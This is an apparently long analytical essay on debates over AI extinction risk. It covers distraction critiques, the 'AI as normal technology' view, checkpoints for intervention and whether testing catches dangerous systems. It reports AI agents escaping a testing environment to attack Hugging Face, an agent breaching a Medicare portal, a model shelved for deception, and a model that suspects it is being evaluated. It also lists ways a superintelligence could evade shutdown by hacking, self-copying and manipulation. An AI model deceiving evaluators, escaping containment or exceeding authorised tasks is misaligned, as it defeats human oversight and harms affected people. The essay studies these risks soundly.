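In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a critical paper on language models whose four authors included the AI researchers Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. The four objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published through the Distributed AI Research Institute. The statement attributes the harms of AI to what people and companies do with automated systems, and calls for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. The four agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks to identify synthetic media, but found these "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts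 slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*.

DAIR repeated its objection in May, when industry leaders signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Its research engineer Dylan Baker told Popular Science that the statement was "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety had organised the statement, answered that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to attend only to them. *Nature*'s editors soon joined the critics. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial, quotes their view that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive".

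After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, critics again argued that concern about future AI distracts from present harms. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) called talk of existential risk a "highly convenient" way to avoid known harms, including those from data centres and military AI. She found it suspicious that executives were calling for a slowdown just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centres and AI in classrooms. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) listed its real problems as fraud, AI-generated sexual images of children, breaches of artists' copyright and deepfakes that subvert democracy. Richard Seymour made the same complaint in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026).

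Ball also thinks the warnings misdirect blame. When journalists wrote that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue", they described it like a criminal and drew attention away from the engineers who had left it a route to the internet. In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic argues that exaggeration does more direct harm, because overstated claims about AI's abilities have encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it is ready. This is plausible for claims that AI is nearly all-knowing, but a warning that AI systems cheat on their tests should have the opposite effect, since a hospital that took it seriously would trust the systems less.

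### Do extinction headlines make people care less about present harms?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether concern about future AI draws the public's attention away from present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, people read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about either AI as an existential threat, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone.

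Study 1 recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024. Study 2 recruited 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain in May, and Study 3 another 4,800 Americans in June. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be. Study 3 included all three ratings. If extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should give immediate harms lower ratings than the control group does. The table shows the differences.

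| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the rise in Study 1 remained clearly significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 fits the distraction argument but narrowly missed significance (adjusted *P* = 0.051). It did not recur in the larger Study 3, where the reported figures suggest a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4 points. In Studies 1 and 3, the headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Even so, participants in Study 3 considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

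The experiments are good evidence against a simple psychological version of the argument, in which reading about extinction makes people worry less about bias or lost jobs. They are weaker evidence about priorities, because a participant can rate every harm a 10, while an editor with one front page has to choose. Reading five headlines also differs from reading months of alarming news. In a statement from the University of Zurich, Hoes drew a more cautious conclusion than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

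Warnings of extinction may also hold the public's attention less well than critics fear. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that warnings of existential risk had not produced sustained public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that messages about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health, raise concern more. They wrote before Coxon's posts reached a mass audience, so public attitudes may have changed since.

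### Searches, grants and legislative time

Interest in extinction risk jumped in the spring of 2023, which makes that year a rough natural test. Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose afterwards by 1.0 and 0.5 standard deviations (a measure of how much a quantity usually varies) compared with the months following ChatGPT's launch. In a simple statistical model that allowed for general interest in AI, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about extinction risk was associated with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and a fall of 0.3 in searches for copyright. For most topics the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Some other influence on searches could explain these associations, and many people who search for copyright aren't thinking about AI.

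Funding for work on present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so they may have made some of these decisions before the alarm about extinction. It is also unknown what the recipients would have received without that alarm.

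In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) assess the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and find it largely unsupported. They reconstruct the argument from press articles as a claim that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether extinction talk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Their evidence includes search and funding trends. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development.

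Swoboda and colleagues make their best points about cause and effect. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than fear of extinction does. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, and tobacco and energy companies usually did so while playing down the risks. Swoboda and colleagues also observe that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses.

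The California example doesn't rule out a loss of attention to present harms, because legislators had to debate and pass the catastrophic-risk bill before Newsom could veto it, and the bills he signed aren't evidence of what else they might have done with that time. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction. Swoboda and colleagues reply that an international summit naturally concentrates on global dangers, just as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than local air pollution. That is a fair explanation, but participants in those three roundtables still weren't discussing discrimination.

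Neither the survey experiments nor the search and grant data measure legislative time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, lists institutional agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention among the questions that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open. A proper test might compare how committees and regulators divided their time before and after a surge of extinction warnings, and estimate how they would have divided it without the warnings. It would need to cover the autumn of 2026, since the search and grant data end in 2023.

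Another problem with the third premise is that the two concerns often do not compete. Rules that require companies to test their systems and hold them responsible for damage could reduce harm from both present and future models. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can worsen other existential risks through their effects on society and politics. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some conflicts remain. For example, removing biased and abusive material from training data may help with present harms while doing little to control a far more capable system.

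### Is the danger people and not machines?

In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan argued that anything people fear from a rogue AI is more likely to come, and sooner, from a "rogue human" with AI's help. They thought focusing on rogue machines could make this danger worse, because the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement were proposing rules that would entrench their own power.

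Swoboda and colleagues call a related line of reasoning the argument from human frailty. In outline, it runs as follows:

1. AI can threaten human existence only in combination with human failings, such as carelessness, malice or bad regulation.
2. People can therefore reduce the threat by reducing those failings.
3. They already have good reasons to do so.
4. There is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios in which a superintelligence takes over.

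One argument for setting aside speculative scenarios about future AI is that the danger comes from human failings. Those failings, as the argument defines them, include giving a machine the wrong instructions, so that it does what people told it to do and not what they should have told it. Specification gaming is then a result of human failings, which supports the argument's premise but makes its conclusion harder to defend. Designers who want to avoid choosing a dangerous proxy need to know what a very capable system might do with it, and that means studying those scenarios.

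Swoboda and colleagues raise a similar objection. If every disaster counts as a human failing when its causes are traced back far enough, the claim that reducing human failings would reduce the risk is trivially true and does not show which failings matter. They add that people may be unable to overcome their weaknesses well enough, and that humanity might get only one chance with a superintelligence. The last point assumes premise 5 of the argument from specification gaming.

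The attack on Hugging Face shows why both human decisions and machine behaviour need attention. Better containment could have prevented it, but engineers can only guard against agents organising themselves if they know that agents can do so. Blaming people also does little to lower the estimated risk of extinction, because a person could use AI to design a deadly pathogen and cause a catastrophe without any machine escaping control.

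### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Seymour calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. On this view, investors who hear that a technology could kill everyone conclude that it must be worth a fortune. Gebru also sees a political motive. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), she accuses executives of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves. She calls the result "regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

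The evidence that fear sells AI is mixed. Lennard acknowledges that AI stocks fell during the September warnings, though a few bad days are weak evidence about the long run. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, examined more than seventy television advertisements for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment, which have little to do with extinction. He nevertheless argues that the warnings help to sell the technology, whether or not anyone intends them to, and writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". Swoboda and colleagues think that selling AI through fear would be risky for a company, since frightened voters and politicians tend to want more regulation.

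Seymour and Ball accept that Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who backed him, are sincere. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving, and Kanchwala (2026) reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he was two months short of receiving it. Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Ball reports in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable". Olle Häggström, who defends concern about superintelligence, is an academic mathematician with no AI company to promote.

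Some of the people offering reassurance about future AI have a financial stake in it. Nick Clegg was president of global affairs at Meta, which builds AI models, when he complained that speculative predictions were crowding out nearer problems. A financial interest isn't enough to refute a claim, because it would then refute both Clegg's claim and those of the executives who warn of extinction, and the two sides can't both be wrong about whether the risk is serious.

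A speaker's interests affect how much weight their word deserves. Suppose a listener thinks it 10% likely that AI poses a serious danger, then hears a warning from an executive who would issue it whether or not the danger was real. The warning gives no evidence either way, so the estimate should stay at 10%. Treating "they would say that" as a rebuttal could wrongly lower it to zero. If the warning came instead from someone five times as likely to give it when the danger was real as when it was not, the odds would rise from 1:9 to 5:9, a probability of about 36%.

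Coxon's sacrifice is strong evidence that he believes what he says, but a sincere person can be mistaken, so the sacrifice alone doesn't justify giving him that factor of five. Ball rightly complains that nobody asked Hubinger how he arrived at his number. The useful response to an expert's warning is to ask for the reasons behind it, which others can check without trusting anyone's motives.

### Priorities and probabilities

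Even if concern about future AI does draw attention away from present harms, that would not show that the risk from future AI is small. If a hospital moves nurses out of its emergency department to prepare for a pandemic, patients may suffer, but their suffering is not evidence that no pandemic is coming.

The choice between the two uses of money depends on more than the size of the risk. Let *d* be the amount by which a programme would lower the chance of extinction, *L* the number of lives at stake, and *B* the number of lives that the same money could save elsewhere. Counting only lives, the programme is the better use of the money if

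*d* × *L* > *B*.

A programme that lowered the chance of extinction by one in ten million would save an expected 800 lives out of eight billion. If the same money could save 1,000 people from present harms, it should go to them, even if the chance of extinction were 10%. The distraction argument is about the harm done by neglecting present problems, not the probability of extinction, so a person could accept it and still think that probability alarmingly high.

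Lazar and colleagues largely separated the likelihood of a rogue AI from the urgency of the risk. They allowed that recent progress might have made a rogue AI more likely, but argued that other risks were more urgent. They also asked why anyone would trust society to manage future dangers if it would not do the hard work of managing present ones. But their case for urgency relied on timing. In 2023 they believed that most signatories of the extinction statement expected runaway AI to be some way off and to require a major scientific advance. Anyone making the same case today needs evidence about the pace of AI progress to argue that much shorter forecasts, such as Paul Christiano's, are wrong.

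## Would ordinary testing and gradual deployment catch the problem in time?

Premise 5 of the argument from specification gaming is that such gaming could defeat human control and cause catastrophe. A person can reject this premise while accepting that AI systems game their goals, and even that far more capable systems are coming soon. A system that games its goals will presumably do so first where little is at stake. If people notice it there, they can correct the system or refuse to give it more important work.

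### Why small failures should come first

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for this view in *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly but slowly, with people and institutions shaping the result. They distinguish three processes that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, innovation turns the methods into products, and adoption puts the products to use. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan gives language models as an example of invention, an AI code editor as a product, and people who use such an editor to make simple apps as early adopters. Adoption can lag behind invention by decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

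Narayanan and Kapoor base their safety argument on this delay. They argue that a system would have to perform reliably in less critical settings long before anyone let it make consequential decisions, and that a system that took commands too literally or lacked common sense would fail there. For example, an assistant that ordered ten thousand paperclips when asked to restock a cupboard would never be put in charge of a factory. They regard deception as an important but "mere engineering problem", and say developers should look for it during development and throughout deployment.

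A simple calculation shows why repeated checks are valuable. Suppose that a system with a dangerous tendency passes through five settings of rising importance, and that people have a 50% chance of noticing the tendency in each. If those chances are independent, the probability that it gets through all five unnoticed is

0.5⁵ ≈ 3%.

Real use also exposes rare faults that testing misses. A fault that appears once in 100,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of turning up in 10,000 test runs, but it is almost certain to turn up in the first million real tasks. Finding faults this way is reassuring as long as people can recover from the first failure.

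Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. In an interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025), Narayanan said power depends on the environment as well as the AI system, and that the environment "is something that we control". An AI that could run an electricity grid has no power over one until somebody connects it or it finds a way in. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add that controlling AI without first aligning it is possible and "doesn't even seem particularly hard". On this view, safety doesn't depend on giving a system good goals, because people can limit what it can access and check what it does.

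In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a May 2026 reply, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that intelligence alone doesn't confer power but thinks it helps a lot in gaining it. Powerful people hire physicists to do the thinking they can't do themselves, and an AI could hire both people and other AIs. The attack on Hugging Face gives this some support, since agents recruited hundreds of others through a message board. But the recruits were copies of similar models already stuck on the same kind of task, so they were much easier to recruit than an army.

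### Does slow adoption still give people time?

Narayanan and Kapoor published the guide in September 2025 partly because readers had taken "normal" to mean unimportant. They expect AI to have profound effects, and their forecast of slow change doesn't assume that capabilities will stall. They therefore thought it odd that interest in their essay surged after the disappointing release of GPT-5. They wrote that a breakthrough the next day shouldn't have made anyone more sceptical of their views either. They emphasise that benefits and risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed", which gives people many chances to shape the outcome.

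Narayanan and Kapoor have clarified their view in a way that weakens the safety argument. In the 1990s, people could learn about the internet at work or at a friend's house while prices fell, so they had some practice before they came to rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor now think AI has removed this buffer, because developers can release a new capability to everyone at once. They still expect its effects to come slowly, because having access to a tool is different from reorganising work around it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Among American doctors, the share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% to 12% between 2023 and 2024.

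This is good evidence that AI will take time to transform medicine. It is weaker evidence about accidents, because an agent with a dangerous tendency may cause one if a single careless developer connects it to the internet, even if the profession as a whole hasn't adopted it.

Oliviahelens objects that slow adoption reveals something about institutions but little about AI. A technology could spread slowly and still differ from every earlier one. Many past predictions of a break with history failed, but that doesn't show that no break can come. Oliviahelens acknowledges that much of the reply overlaps with an earlier critique by Scott Alexander, which the guide had already answered. Narayanan and Kapoor thought Alexander had mostly talked past them. He treated recursive self-improvement as central, whereas they expect obstacles outside an AI system to remain however much it improves its own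 design. A better AI still can't conduct a clinical trial in an afternoon or reform an air traffic control system that depends on mid-twentieth-century technology.

That answer is strongest for activities that need many people to cooperate, and weaker where a system could get around an obstacle instead of removing it. For example, an AI wouldn't need to persuade the owner of a computer network to modernise it before breaking in.

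Narayanan and Kapoor have also given self-improvement more attention over time. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan said he didn't expect it to be an exception to the usual pattern of slow adoption, and saw no need for extraordinary steps such as pausing AI. The guide concedes in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote in Seoul in July, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some future discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as the example. He took the possibility seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it".

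In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor founded STABL with the AI researcher Rishi Bommasani. The nonprofit will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep rising quickly and describe alignment as only one of several defences, of which society's resilience is the most neglected. They see AI advancing rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, with a widening gap between those tasks and open-ended work. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced.

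If that gap persists, it may delay self-improvement, but it offers little protection against hacking. An agent can easily check whether it has broken into a system, so hacking is among the tasks on which AI is improving fastest.

Paul Christiano argued in the interview with Patel that danger can begin before deployment, because a system trained entirely inside a data centre could have abilities that gave people very little chance of controlling it. If he is right, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would provide no protection, because the developer itself would be using the dangerous system. Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that limits on what a system can reach also hold inside the company that builds it.

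### Where could people step in?

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct a related argument, which they call the checkpoints for intervention argument. It grants that a superintelligence might one day exist and have goals that conflict with human values. It then proceeds as follows:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. People have an opportunity to intervene at each checkpoint.
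3. People can therefore prevent a catastrophe by making good decisions at those points.

Steven Pinker advised anyone worried about a malevolent and tamperproof "Doomsday Computer" not to build one. In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, suggested that people would notice an AI trying to wipe them out and would turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk from AI, though mainly from people misusing it.

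Swoboda and colleagues see ways that each checkpoint could fail.

| Checkpoint | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to build a superintelligence | Developers may not recognise what they are about to build, or may not agree to stop. |
| Keeping control of the energy, chips and other resources it needs | It could earn money by trading and manipulate people into helping it. |
| Deciding whether to automate the whole economy | It could manipulate the economic systems that already exist. |
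| Keeping it away from weapons of mass destruction | It could hack into military networks without anyone granting access. |
| Shutting it down | It could copy itself elsewhere, or work its way so deeply into power and financial networks that removing it would cause chaos. |

They find the last four unconvincing because these come after the superintelligence exists. It would be better than people at hacking, persuasion and planning, so it would expect their attempts to stop it. This is a fair reply to anyone who grants that a hostile superintelligence exists and relies on an off switch, but it is less effective against someone who expects AI abilities to develop unevenly. A system might be superb at hacking but mediocre at persuasion, in which case people who controlled its power supply could still stop it.

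Whether AI will become superhumanly persuasive therefore matters for the later checkpoints. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Oliviahelens thinks the evidence is already proving them wrong, and cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than people in most one-on-one debates. The study is relevant but doesn't refute the prediction, because someone who changes their opinion in a debate risks nothing, while an engineer who hands over a password may lose a job.

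People can also lose control of an AI system in one place without losing it everywhere. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out of their testing environment but did not gain control of OpenAI or the power stations that supplied it. The checkpoints argument works if even one barrier holds. But a system that has learned to defeat one barrier by deceiving people may be able to use the same skill against the next, so five checkpoints may offer much less protection than five independent ones would.

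Swoboda and colleagues consider the decision to build a superintelligence the most promising place to intervene. Intervening then would require people to recognise dangerous abilities in advance and cooperate to prohibit them. Some abilities emerge unexpectedly as models grow, and researchers still understand little of how the models work. Tools for examining a model's internal workings can also produce plausible but wrong explanations.

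Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that people would be able to prevent a catastrophe, and they may still fail to do so. To show that premise 5 is false, a defender would have to show that people will recognise the warnings and act on them.

### What did the failures of 2026 show?

In one episode, tests revealed a model's propensity to misbehave before customers had it, and the developer shelved it as a result, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. The model was OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said it had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

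The decision shows that a test can stop a commercially valuable model, but not how many flawed models pass such tests. OpenAI also set the standard and judged the result itself. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed the company by perhaps a month or two. A warning that meant stopping development for years would test the company's restraint much more.

The attack on Hugging Face in July fits the argument less well. It began during OpenAI's own testing, and one of the models involved was internal. In the sequence of invention, products and adoption, this was the stage at which people were supposed to find faults safely. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a test connected to real computers is already a kind of deployment. That reply is reasonable, but it means that precautions must begin in the laboratory, well before anyone considers a product ready.

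In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The small scale of the harm fits the argument that minor failures will come before major ones. The delay is more troubling, because a government can't tighten its defences or question a developer about an incident it hasn't heard of. If Christiano is right that superintelligence could arrive within a year, waiting about three months for news would use up a quarter of the time available to respond.

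These failures don't by themselves show that AI is abnormal. The journalist Derek Thompson summarises Narayanan and Kapoor as saying that new technologies normally go through an early period of "safety chaos" before regulation catches up. Railways and cars fit that description, and society survived their early accidents and went on to regulate them. The comparison supports the same hope for AI only if its early accidents are also survivable, which is disputed in premise 5.

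People also need some agreement about which incidents should worry them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report from February 2026, proposes five warning levels. At level 0 nobody has observed any indicator of loss of control, such as a system strategically changing its behaviour to evade evaluation. Level 1 covers indicators seen only in research or controlled evaluations, and level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point to the same indicator. Such a scale could help people recognise a pattern they might miss in individual incidents, provided developers promptly report what they see.

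### Do tests show how a system behaves elsewhere?

Testing can catch a dangerous system only if behaviour in tests is a good guide to behaviour outside them. Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay gives examples where it wasn't. Epic, a hospital software company, built a tool to predict sepsis that seemed highly accurate in internal validation. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The developers of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, Sydney, evidently hadn't expected conversations to last beyond a few turns, and the chatbot behaved bizarrely in longer ones.

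Narayanan and Kapoor use failures like these to explain why people adopt AI slowly where safety matters. But hospitals were already using the sepsis tool when researchers found how badly it performed, so the case also shows that misleading tests can lead people to adopt a system in a critical setting.

Neither of those systems had to recognise a test to do better in one, but newer models may be able to recognise them. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Very few of the cases could therefore show how the model behaves when the idea of a test doesn't occur to it. The figure is not a rate of deception, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without being convinced of it, and can suspect a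 test without changing what it does.

Suppose testers run 1,000 cases, and the model behaves well in all of them but suspects it is being tested in 960. If suspicion doesn't affect its behaviour, the testers can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.3% of similar cases. If suspicion might be why it behaved well, only the other 40 cases are informative, and they rule out, with the same confidence, only misbehaviour rates above about 7%. Those 40 cases may also be unusual in some way, which would make them a poor sample of ordinary work.

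Suspicion would be less of a problem if the model felt it just as often in real use, since it might then behave equally well there. The dangerous case is a model that can tell the difference. In the earlier example of five settings, suppose there is a 20% chance that the system recognises every check and behaves well throughout, and that otherwise each check is independent and has a 50% chance of exposing it. The probability that it gets through unnoticed is then

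0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 22%.

Adding more checks of the same kind would never bring this below 20%. Checks that work differently, such as surprise audits of real work or inspections of a model's internal activity, could if the system couldn't anticipate them.

A system that games its goals may well not fail in minor settings. A machine that misunderstands its instructions would reveal the fault early, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face had a different fault. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and carried it out anyway. A system that understands what its designers want, like Ajeya Cotra's hypothetical Alex, may have little reason to misbehave in a minor setting and much more reason once it has access to something valuable.

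Narayanan and Kapoor give two answers. The first is that people have advantages over the systems they test, such as being able to inspect a system's internals. They acknowledge that how much this helps depends on the system's design and on how much developers invest in the necessary tools. The second is to rely less on trust. A company that gives an agent access to one folder doesn't need to know how the agent would behave with access to the whole network. This second answer is probably their best, but it works only while people are willing to keep the restrictions, even after a long record of good behaviour has made them seem unnecessary.

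### Would competition push developers past the warnings?

Even a clear warning does no good if developers feel unable to act on it. Suppose that a company sees a sign of danger with probability *q* of being real. Going ahead would earn the company *g*, and a real failure would cost it *c*. Counting only its own money, the company gains on average by going ahead whenever

*g* > *q* × *c*.

A 5% chance of a failure that would cost the company $20 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, so for the company, a lead over its rivals worth $2 billion would justify the risk. If the same failure would cost everyone else $1 trillion, their expected loss is $50 billion, but the company won't count that loss unless the law or its own conscience requires it to.

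Narayanan and Kapoor think businesses have good reasons to avoid poorly controlled AI, because it would make too many errors to be worth using. They give the example of self-driving cars, where Cruise fell behind its competitor Waymo in large part because it lost its licence, and safety problems contributed to Uber's failure. The threat of losing a licence made *c* in the inequality large enough to matter. The example supports their view that regulation can make safety profitable, but it doesn't show that competition alone would.

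They also doubt that countries must race to the bottom on safety. American state legislatures introduced about 700 AI bills in 2024 and passed dozens of them, despite constant talk of a race with China. Where competition undermines safety in an industry, the essay recommends rules for that industry. However, it explicitly leaves out military AI, where rivalry between countries is most direct.

Oliviahelens thinks the premise that AI will earn trust gradually is already out of date. The US armed forces use AI widely, and the Pentagon asked for unrestricted access to Anthropic's leading model for "all lawful purposes". Many people also let AI answer their emails unsupervised. Oliviahelens also argues that even developers who care deeply about safety may move faster than they would like, because they believe the world will be safer if they reach superintelligence before a less careful rival.

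In 2023, no leading AI developer joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested. Swoboda and colleagues argue that if companies wouldn't pause while the profits from AI were still limited, there is little reason to expect restraint when the stakes are highest. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra counts against the strongest version of this claim, because OpenAI didn't wait for its competitors to do the same. But OpenAI acted after a particular model failed a test, while the 2023 letter asked companies to pause because of what future models might do.

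Christiano told Patel that China could steal an American company's most advanced AI in the middle of an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid AI self-improvement. The company might then be unable to slow down, even if it saw its models behaving dangerously, because a rival would have the same models. He wants developers to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

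Many people in the industry seem to doubt that companies can manage the pace alone. In July 2026, more than 1,300 people from leading AI companies, including some executives, signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. The New York Times' *When AI goes rogue* (2026) mentions a recent speech in which Xi Jinping warned against "loss of control" of AI, which some people took to mean humanity losing control of the technology. It also sees a precedent for cooperation in the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union regulated nuclear weapons despite their rivalry. But both countries had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki before they agreed to any limits. If governments wait for equally clear evidence about AI, they would be relying on people being able to recover from the first disaster.

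## When is it sound to extrapolate a trend?

Premise 4 of the argument from specification gaming is that far more capable systems are coming soon. How long governments and developers have to act on a warning depends on whether this is true. Anyone who asserts or denies it is making a forecast, usually by extrapolating a trend, which means assuming that a measured pattern of change will continue.

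Forecasters often work in four steps. Suppose a city wants to know when a new bridge will open. The forecaster first chooses a reference class, a set of similar past cases, such as large bridges from the last thirty years. They then look up the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that class. Perhaps 70 out of 100 such bridges opened late. Next they extrapolate from this bridge's measured progress, say ten metres of deck a week. Finally, they adjust for known causes of change, such as a strike planned for the spring.

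Starting from past cases helps because experts can misjudge a technology in the same direction for a long time. For several decades, forecasts of what nuclear power would cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three, as Farmer and Lafond (2015) point out in *How predictable is technological progress?*

### Which reference class does AI belong to?

People who argue about extinction use at least three reference classes. Past technologies, such as railways and electricity, often did harm, but none wiped out humanity. Past doomsday predictions all failed. But many species died out after a more capable one arrived, as the Neanderthals did after modern humans spread into Europe.

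A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, shows how far apart these classes can put the answer. If an outcome has occurred *s* times in *n* cases, the rule puts the chance that it occurs in the next case at

(*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

If someone counts 100 major technologies and no extinctions, the estimate for AI is 1 in 102, or about 1%. If someone else counts ten species that met a more capable competitor, eight of which died out, the estimate is 9 in 12, or 75%.

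All three classes have problems. Anyone alive to count doomsday predictions will find that they failed, even if such predictions are sometimes right. The displaced species are a biased sample too, because people remember the Neanderthals and forget the rats and crows that live comfortably among humans. Using past technologies as the class means assuming that AI will remain a tool that people operate, contrary to premise 5. Choosing a class therefore settles most of the dispute before anyone counts the cases. Averaging the 1% and the 75% would give 38%, but that number would mainly reflect the choice to weight the two classes equally.

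Reference classes are more useful for narrower questions, such as whether a steady improvement in some technology will continue for a few more years. That question has dozens of past cases with known outcomes.

### Simple methods and damped trends

The researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised several competitions to test forecasting methods. Competitors receive the early part of a real series of numbers, such as a company's sales, and forecast the hidden later part. The first competition, in 1982, used 1,001 series, and the third, in 2000, used 3,003. In both, complex statistical methods were on average no more accurate than simple ones, and averaging the forecasts of several methods usually beat relying on one. Simple methods have since lost some of their advantage. A hybrid of a simple method and a neural network won the fourth competition in 2018, and machine-learning methods took the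 top places in the fifth, which used sales data from Walmart.

One simple method that did well was the damped trend, which assumes that growth gradually fades. If a series now grows by *b* per step, and *φ* is a number between 0 and 1, the forecast growth over *h* steps is

*b* × (*φ* + *φ*² + … + *φ*ʰ).

With *φ* = 0.9, a damped forecast grows as much in ten steps as it would in 5.9 steps at the present rate, and its total growth never exceeds 9 steps' worth. Damping helps because sales and output rarely keep growing at their recent pace, so a straight-line forecast tends to be too high.

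Damping greatly changes forecasts of fast-growing quantities. Something that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years. If damping with *φ* = 0.9 reduces the number of doublings in each successive four-month period, it grows only about 19-fold. But the competitions mostly covered business and economic data over short periods, and few of those series were growing several-fold a year. Their results are a good reason to ask whether AI progress will slow, but they don't show how much damping to apply.

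### How forecasting errors grow

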